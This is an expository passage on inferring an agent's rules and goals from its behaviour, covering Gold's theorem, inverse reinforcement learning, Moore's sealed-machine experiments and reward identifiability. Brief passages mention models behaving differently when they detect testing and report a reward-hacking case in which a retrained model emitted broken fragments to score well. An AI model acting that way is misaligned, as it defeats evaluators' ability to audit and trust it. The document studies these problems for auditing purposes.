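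If an auditor guesses that an agent has no transfer limit when the limit is $200, no transfer will ever show that the guess is wrong. An auditor who always guesses that the limit is the largest transfer so far avoids this mistake, but won't learn that the agent can transfer $1 million until it does.

Recording refused requests solves the problem. Suppose the record lists every request and whether the agent paid it, so that each entry pairs a situation with an action. The auditor can then guess "no limit" until a refusal appears. A refused request for $500 rules out "no limit" and every limit of $500 or more, which leaves 499 candidates. This reasoning is sound only if the limit caused the refusal. If the agent also refuses payments when the account is nearly empty, the auditor needs to know the balance too.

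Background knowledge can also help. If the auditor knows that any limit would be at most $1 million, a single larger transfer proves that there is none. The auditor can guess that the limit equals the largest transfer seen so far, and switch to "no limit" if a transfer above $1 million appears.

As with random sentences, the absence of large transfers is informative if the auditor knows how often an unlimited agent would make them. If such an agent would exceed $200 in one transfer out of 1,000, the chance that 5,000 independent transfers all stay within $200 is about 0.7 percent. In an example from Shafer, Alice and Bob have lunch together at a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. Bob always orders pasta or soup, so Alice comes to expect that he will not order salad. Her inference is reasonable because salad was available every day. If the cafeteria had never served it, Bob's orders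 would not show whether he would eat it.

### Situations that never arise

The same problem affects deterministic policies when the record omits some situations. Suppose the company tests its payment agent only on weekdays. One candidate policy has a limit of $200 every day, while another has the same limit on weekdays but no limit on weekends. Both policies produce the same record however long the test lasts. Refused requests do not distinguish them, because both policies refuse the same requests on weekdays.

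If 20 situations never arise and the agent has two possible actions in each, 2²⁰ policies, or more than a million, agree with any record of what it does in the other situations. The obstacle in Gold's theorem is different, because a text eventually presents the whole target, while this record never covers those 20 situations.

Papazov and Flammarion handle such gaps by letting the inputs come from any restricted source and requiring the learner to match the target only on inputs from that source. Their learner may settle on a small program that gives the right answer for every weekday request. The program will also give some answer for a Saturday request, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent would give the same one.

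Restricting the inputs can also make learning less efficient. In 1978 Gold showed that an efficient learner can identify a finite-state machine from a well-chosen set of inputs and outputs whose total size is polynomial in the number of states. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this result fails if the inputs can come from an arbitrary source. The usual fast methods combine two apparent states if no observed continuation distinguishes them, but a restricted source may never supply a continuation that does. Papazov and Flammarion propose first combining the states with the most evidence of similarity. They prove that this method can also fail, even with unrestricted inputs, although it works on the trajectories of some specially designed machines.

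### Detours as evidence of a constraint

Robotics researchers face a similar problem in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, where they try to infer rules from demonstrations, such as the distance that drivers keep when merging onto a highway. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize its total reward, which is calculated by a function that scores situations and actions. A constraint either forbids some actions or limits the total penalty they may add up to. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, any demonstration is consistent with everything being allowed.

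To avoid this answer, most methods assume that the reward function is known and that the demonstrator earns nearly as much reward as the rules permit. A detour is then evidence of a constraint. If a driver could save time by crossing a bridge but never does, crossing it is probably forbidden. The learner computes the best route under the constraints it has inferred so far, then marks as forbidden the parts of that route that the demonstrator avoids. It repeats this until its routes match the demonstrations.

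Scobee and Sastry gave a probabilistic version in 2020. If C is a set of constraints and r(τ) is the reward for a route τ, then

P(τ | C) = e^(r(τ)) / Z(C) if C permits τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^(r(τ)) over all permitted routes. A demonstrator who follows this formula usually chooses a route with a high reward, but sometimes chooses a worse one.

Suppose the driver has three routes: a bridge with a reward of 10, a main road with a reward of 9 and a long way round with a reward of 2. The driver takes the main road ten times. The formula gives these probabilities.

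| What the rules forbid | Probability of taking the road once | Probability of taking it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9% | 0.0002% |
| The bridge | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| The bridge and the long way round | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the bridge makes the observations about 500,000 times as probable. Also forbidding the long way round raises their probability slightly, by less than one percentage point. A learner that only maximized this probability would therefore forbid everything the driver had not done. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by penalizing each added constraint. With a suitable penalty, the learner forbids the bridge but not the long way round.

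The known reward provides the negative evidence that a record of permitted actions lacks. For the payment agent, this evidence would be a large invoice of which it pays only $200, even though paying more would earn it more reward. A record of small invoices paid in full would reveal little about the limit. The inference also fails if the observer is wrong about the reward. A driver who enjoys the scenery on the main road may avoid the bridge even if the rules allow it. The observer would then have to infer the driver's goals too, which is a harder problem.

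Two explanations can also fit every demonstration but lead to different predictions in other situations. Liu and colleagues compare a constraint with a penalty. Suppose one observer concludes that the bridge is forbidden, and another concludes that crossing it reduces the driver's reward from 10 to 8.5. Both correctly predict that the driver will take the main road, which has a reward of 9. If roadworks reduce the main road's reward to 8, the first observer still predicts the main road, but the second now predicts the bridge.

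A constraint that predicts the demonstrations well may still not be the rule the demonstrator used. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) considers a robot that must not hit a tree. The learner infers the larger set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid the tree, rather than the tree's location. A fast-moving robot may enter this set while it is still several metres away. The set depends on how quickly the robot can stop or turn, so it may be wrong for a robot with different brakes.

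### The smallest rule within a size limit

Other methods do not require the observer to know what the system is trying to achieve. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) describes a system's behavior with a finite automaton or a formula in linear temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events, such as "a reply eventually follows every request". The paper uses only positive examples because collecting negative ones could require a medical device to injure a patient or a self-driving car to hit a pedestrian. An observer of a sealed system also sees only what the system does.

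The smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true", which permits every sequence of events. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of such methods, notes that this formula provides no insight into the examples. Looking for the rule that permits the fewest sequences does not solve the problem, because that rule permits only the sequences already seen. Roy and colleagues therefore combine the two preferences. Given a size limit n, they look for a rule that meets these conditions:

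- It permits every recorded sequence.
- Its size is at most n.
- No other rule that meets the first two conditions permits a proper subset of the sequences it permits.

Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko had introduced this approach for automata in 2018.

The size limit n can greatly affect how far the learner generalizes from the same recorded runs. Suppose a device clicked once in one run and three times in another. A one-state automaton that permits both runs must permit any number of clicks. With two states, the smallest set an automaton can permit that includes both runs is all runs with an odd number of clicks. With five states, an automaton can permit only runs with one or three clicks.

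To find the automaton, Roy and colleagues start with one that permits every sequence. They use a program that solves logical puzzles to search for another automaton that is within the size limit, accepts the examples and permits some, but not all, of the sequences the current one permits. They repeat the search until no such automaton exists. With two states, the search might start with an automaton that permits any number of clicks, then find one that permits one or more, and then one that permits only odd numbers. An earlier algorithm generated negative examples to push the learner towards smaller languages. The new search took about as long but needed about a tenth as many rounds. For temporal formulas, Roy and colleagues still use some generated negative examples, which help the search but are not evidence that the system would not produce those sequences.

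This approach does not escape Gold's theorem, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge about the earlier version. There are only finitely many automata with at most n states, so if the target is one of them, the method eventually identifies it from a text. But the observer of a sealed system may not know a suitable n. If n is too large for the number of examples, the method may rule out behavior that the system would produce. Several rules may also meet the conditions, and the algorithm returns only one of them.

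In 2017, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz avoided the formula "true" in a different way. They looked for short formulas that distinguish demonstrations from random runs of the same system. "True" holds equally in both, so it has no value as an explanation. The method needs a model of the system to generate the random runs, and an outside observer may not have one.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

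An observer who can choose the system's inputs does not have to wait for an informative situation. Edward Moore studied this kind of testing in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. The experimenter can press a machine's buttons and record its outputs, but cannot look inside. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results. The other machine might, for example, count the button presses and change its behavior just after the experiment ends.

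An experimenter who knows how many internal states the machine has can identify it with a long enough experiment, provided that no two states are equivalent and the machine can get from any state to any other. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states, as Moore showed with machines that work like combination locks. A lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code needs only a few states, but an experimenter may have to try a million codes to open it.

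A test can also destroy the information the experimenter wants. Moore described a machine with two buttons in which three states, A, B and C, initially look the same. Pressing one button sends A and C to the same state, and pressing the other sends A and B to the same state. For any two of these states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can determine which of the three the machine started in, because the first press always makes two of them indistinguishable. Moore also considered experiments on several copies of a machine that all start in the same state, which avoid this problem. Software testers can often do the same by restarting a saved copy, unless the software depends on outside services or stored data they cannot reset.

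Choosing tests well can reduce the number needed. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set of all constraints that could explain an expert's behavior. They give two methods for deciding where to explore next and prove bounds on how many samples each requires. One method steadily reduces the error in the estimated costs of actions.

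For a language model, complete testing is possible only in principle. Papazov and Flammarion note that a transformer, the network behind most current language models, amounts to a complex finite-state machine if it has finite precision and a limited context. A finite table could therefore record its response to every input. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs only ten pieces long. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and many different policies will fit the results.

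Language models also often choose their outputs at random, so one response does not rule out others. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might still comply once in every 1,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of refusing 3,000 times in a row. And if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, it may follow different policies in the two. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, just as more weekday requests would not reveal what the payment agent does at weekends.

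### What logs and labels are evidence of

A log of an AI agent's completed actions, such as the bank transfers it made, shows that the agent can take those actions but provides little evidence about what it would refuse to do. A log that also includes requests and refusals is much more useful, because an observer can see what the agent did when it could have done something else. What stopped an action also matters. If the agent tries to transfer $900 and the bank's software blocks the payment, the log is evidence of a limit in the software, but it also shows that the agent's own policy allowed the attempt.

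Labelled violations require similar care, because the agent's actual policy may differ from the rule people want it to follow. Suppose the agent transfers $900 and an auditor marks this as a violation. The label is a negative example of the intended rule, since it shows that the limit should be below $900, but the transfer is a positive example of the agent's actual policy. A thousand such labels could help an observer identify the rule the company wants without showing any transfer that the agent would refuse.

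Karbasi and colleagues' hallucination detector needs labels for incorrect statements and a way to check whether the model can produce a given statement. Someone auditing an agent usually cannot look up which actions its policy allows and has to test the agent to find out.

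## Inferring a system's goals from its policy

Even if the auditor of the payment agent learns exactly what the agent does in every situation, the auditor may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent always pays invoices on the day they arrive, it may be trying to please suppliers, avoid late fees or empty the account. It may also have no goal and be following a fixed instruction.

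Many goals can fit the same policy, so even the complete policy does not identify the system's goal, and more observations of the same behavior cannot narrow the candidates down. Gold's theorem describes a different kind of difficulty. A complete text would identify the language, because two different languages always differ on some string, but Gold's learner only ever sees a finite part of the text.

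E. Mark Gold was interested in goals as well as languages. Gold's 1965 doctoral thesis was titled *Models of Goal-Seeking and Learning*, and in 1971, four years after the paper on languages, Gold published "Universal goal-seekers" in the same journal. Most research on inferring goals, however, comes from control theory, economics and reinforcement learning.

### Many rewards for one policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or with a record of behavior, and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their setting, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and each step earns a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count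 for less, so the agent maximizes the expected value of

(first reward) + γ × (second reward) + γ² × (third reward) + …

Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged.

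Shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are optimal. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot receives a reward only at its destination. Let Φ be 5 at a café on the way and 0 everywhere else. With the added term, entering the café increases the robot's reward by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving reduces it by 5. If the robot leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. If it stays forever, it loses 0.5 at each step, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting. The robot's best route is therefore unchanged,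 but an observer who inferred the new reward might conclude that entering cafés is one of the robot's goals.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves open for one kind of agent. This agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so it sometimes picks inferior actions, and a number λ controls how often. If π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s, an observer can choose any value v(s) for each state and set

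f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The observed policy is optimal for this reward f, whatever values the observer chose. With 100 states and five actions, the reward function has 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 of the reward function's numbers remain free. The policy shows how much the agent prefers one action to another, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from reward the agent expects later.

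### A goal and a planner

These results assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. People make systematic mistakes, and an unfamiliar machine may too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

They divide behavior into two hidden parts. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and which contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, and looks for a pair that satisfies

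p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose a system approves every request it receives. At least three simple pairs explain this.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for approving, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
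| −1 for approving, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Approves, whatever the reward is |

The first system's goal is to approve requests, and it does so. The second system's goal is not to approve them, and it fails every time. The third has no goal. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the same three constructions work for every deterministic policy, with "approving" replaced by whatever the policy does in each situation.

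An observer who only wants to predict the system can use any of the three explanations. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the system achieve its goals, or to predict what a more competent version would do. A helper who believes the first explanation would approve more requests, and one who believes the second would stop. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

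### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Horning's learner and Chater and Vitányi's both relied on a preference for simple explanations, so it is natural to try the same here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a program for a pair that fits can turn it into a program for the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a short addition, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
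2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into any of the three pairs in the table, again with a short addition.
3. Those three pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit.

For example, suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million bits and each addition takes at most 1,000. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,000 bits, and each of the three pairs in the table needs at most 1,001,000, so the intended pair can be at most 2,000 bits shorter than any of them.

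The policy also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. If a planner p and a reward R fit the policy, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input and then runs p. The flip adds almost nothing to the length of the program, since minimizing is about as simple as maximizing. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little reason to think that a person wants what they pursue rather than its opposite.

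A gap of 2,000 bits would still matter a great deal to a Bayesian learner that halves a program's weight for each extra bit. So the argument also needs the claim that the intended pair is no simpler than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, without proving it, that for people the intended pair is considerably more complex, and they give several reasons. A correct account of human planning would have to include the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and within one person, so a particular pair includes choices that the policy does not determine. And nobody has found a simple method for extracting goals from behavior, though people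 have thought about human rationality for thousands of years.

The conjecture is plausible for people but may not hold for some machines. The shortest description of a chess program's moves is probably its search procedure together with the rule for winning. In that case the intended pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not count against it or clearly favor it.

Horning's learner could overcome a poor initial preference with more examples, because its candidate grammars gave different probabilities to the next string. But all the pairs that fit a policy predict the same actions, so observing more actions cannot test the observer's initial preference among them.

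### Objections and normative assumptions

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest possible code, but that person would already have to know the intended pair to design it. The argument therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, those in which the additions are short.

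Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. The first planner in the table runs the whole policy once for each available action to find the one that earns a reward, but an appendix to the paper describes a faster planner that reads the reward's source code, detects that it only checks actions against a policy, and runs that policy once. The pair with no goal adds almost no running time. A third proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but an observer can still combine them, for instance by using the third explanation in half of all situations and the first in the rest.

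Stuart Russell questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argued that when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about that game, but described playing chess against a young daughter, trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. If Kasparov beat a small child, he might well have been trying to lose too. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge about prize money, reputations and parents, which can't be learned from the moves.

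Mindermann and Armstrong use the term normative assumptions for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions, and they cannot have learned all of them from watching behavior. Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply them, since human writing is full of judgments about motives. When the question was about Kasparov's match against the computer, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-3 was that he wanted to win. When the opponent was his daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

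This is a reasonable way to get the missing assumptions, but it has limits. The model evaluates a written description, and someone has to decide that "the man let her win" is the right description of what happened. People also describe their own goals badly, so the text a model learns from may be wrong about those goals. Armstrong adds that a system guided by such a model would have to apply words such as "human" and "flourishing" correctly in situations nobody has written about. The assumptions in human writing are also mostly about people, so they may mislead an observer of an AI system, which may plan and fail in ways that people do not.

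### The same goal under different conditions

If the observer does know how the agent plans, they can identify the reward from richer evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents of the kind described above, observing two agents with the same reward is enough if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. The observer can then recover the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behavior.

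Suppose a payment agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can pay an invoice today or hold it until tomorrow, and holds it 73 percent of the time. If λ is 1, holding must be worth 1 more than paying, since e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. The agent may get an immediate reward of 1 for holding, or it may expect to benefit later. The observer then watches a copy with the same reward but a discount factor of zero, so it ignores the future. If the copy also holds the invoice 73 percent of the time, the extra reward is immediate. If it holds the invoice half the time, the immediate rewards are equal, and the first agent's preference comes entirely from expected future rewards.

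In general, the two policies give one equation for each combination of state and action, and the unknowns are the values that the two agents place on each state. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 equations and only 200 unknowns. The equations usually have a unique solution apart from the constant, but they fail to determine the reward if, for instance, the agents' actions have no effect on what happens next. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether a set of agents is informative enough.

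A deadline can take the place of a second agent. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future rewards to consider, so changes in its behavior help an observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in some environments where every action has a predictable result. If the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every other state in at most d moves, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what reward the agent receives at the end.

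An observer who can choose the environments does better still. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer set the rules for how actions lead to new states. Its algorithm recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a machine that acts for a person in one task after another, where the person gives a demonstration whenever the machine's choice surprises them. The researchers counted these surprises, as one might count the wrong guesses of Gold's learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent is already competent. The observer guesses the reward at each step while the agent is still learning to earn it.

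None of this works if the agent's rationality is completely unknown. A planner that ignores the reward can return the observed policy in every environment, so Mindermann and Armstrong's result still holds after any number of experiments.

### Which ambiguities matter

An observer may not need to find the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what each source of data leaves undetermined about the reward with what each use of the reward requires. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result.

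Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent usually, but not always, picks the best action, its full policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change, shaping and what they call redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Neither change affects which policies are best in the same environment, so an engineer who wants a second robot to do the first robot's job in the same building can use any reward that fits the first robot's policy.

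Redistribution can do great harm when the environment changes. Suppose a driver who crosses a bridge is late half the time. Crossing is worth 5 on average if the reward is 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, or if it is the reverse, so no record of the driver's choices can distinguish the two rewards. If repairs then ensure that everyone arrives on time, crossing is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

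Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of some actions have changed, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly may imply any values for those actions in the new environment. The theorem requires a reward that can vary with an action's outcome, because redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Shaping is safer because it preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

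Skalse and colleagues also compare data in which people judge pairs of behaviors. Judgments with some random error can contain more information than perfect ones. Perfect judgments show only the order of preferences, for example that a person prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. They do not show whether the person would prefer the bus to a gamble between the train and walking. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the rate of mistakes shows how large the differences are. Measuring this requires a great many judgments and a correct model of the errors, and they acknowledge that such models rarely hold exactly.

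### Objectives recovered from language models

Researchers have recently tried to infer what language models learned to pursue during training. They check their answers using models they trained on a known objective.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They gave each model the same prompts before and after this training and collected pairs of continuations about 20 tokens (words or word-pieces) long. They then looked for a reward function, in the form of a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, that usually scores the trained model's continuation higher. Their method gives a probability distribution over the possible weights rather than a single answer, so it shows how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

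The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text well. Their average scores differed by 1.3 standard deviations for a model with one billion parameters and by 1.8 for one with eight billion. On a separate test of helpfulness, the reward picked the preferred answer about 73 percent of the time for both sizes, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds, and the distribution became narrower each time. They also retrained the original model with the recovered rewards. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which a model scores high without doing what its trainers want. The model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments such as "Edit.And....". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent.

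That is good evidence that the later rewards were useful. The narrower distribution is weaker evidence, because more data can also make an observer confident in the wrong answer if the true objective is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They used smaller models, with up to 410 million parameters. When they retrained a model with the recovered rewards, about 6 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 percent for a standard method and 4 percent for the true reward.

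Their results also show that a reward can classify text well without being close to the true one. In the following table, higher classification scores (F1) and lower distances are better.

| Method | Classification score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum entropy) | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Focus on pairs the reward ranks poorly | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| The same, with correct toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

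The second method classifies best but is the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. Patel and colleagues also prove that their extra requirements leave fewer rewards that fit. Any additional requirement does this, even a mistaken one, so the proof does not guarantee that the true reward is among those left.

Both projects avoid the hardest parts of the problem. They treat each continuation as a single action, so there are no later rewards to confuse with immediate ones. Both also start with a model known to have been trained towards the reward, which rules out a planner that seeks the opposite or has no goal. An auditor examining another company's finished model may not know what it was trained to do or have an earlier version to compare it with, and would want to find goals that nobody intended.

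### A narrower class or richer evidence

A learner can avoid the limit in Gold's theorem if the class of languages is narrower or the evidence is richer, and the same two remedies apply to inferring goals. Bou and colleagues narrow the class of possible goals to weighted sums of features. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for rewards, written as short programs, that explain an expert's behavior. People can read and check these programs more easily than a reward stored in a neural network.

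Narrowing the class is riskier for goals than for languages. If a learner wrongly excludes the target language, the text may eventually contradict every remaining candidate. An observer who wrongly assumes that a system always picks the action with the highest immediate reward will never meet a contradiction, because under that assumption some reward fits any policy. Evidence from a second environment can expose the error. If no single reward explains the policies in both environments, a case that Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for, the observer knows that some assumption was wrong.

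Evidence from inside a system can reveal more about its goals than its policy does, just as computational traces helped with languages. In an example from the appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Her reasoning would distinguish them. If she wants the money, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates them from his manner and calls if they are below one half.

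Researchers are beginning to collect this kind of evidence from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior in altered environments with probes, small programs used to look for information about the goal in a model's internal activity. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective of a trained language model as a separate network, then searches that network for features associated with reward hacking.

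Such evidence needs interpretation too. Alice's program might contain a variable named "chance of winning" that actually measures something else, so an auditor would have to check that its value rises when her cards improve and falls when they get worse. In a neural network the variables have no names, so the auditor must first work out which patterns of activity represent the cards, the opponent and the outcome the system is trying to bring about.
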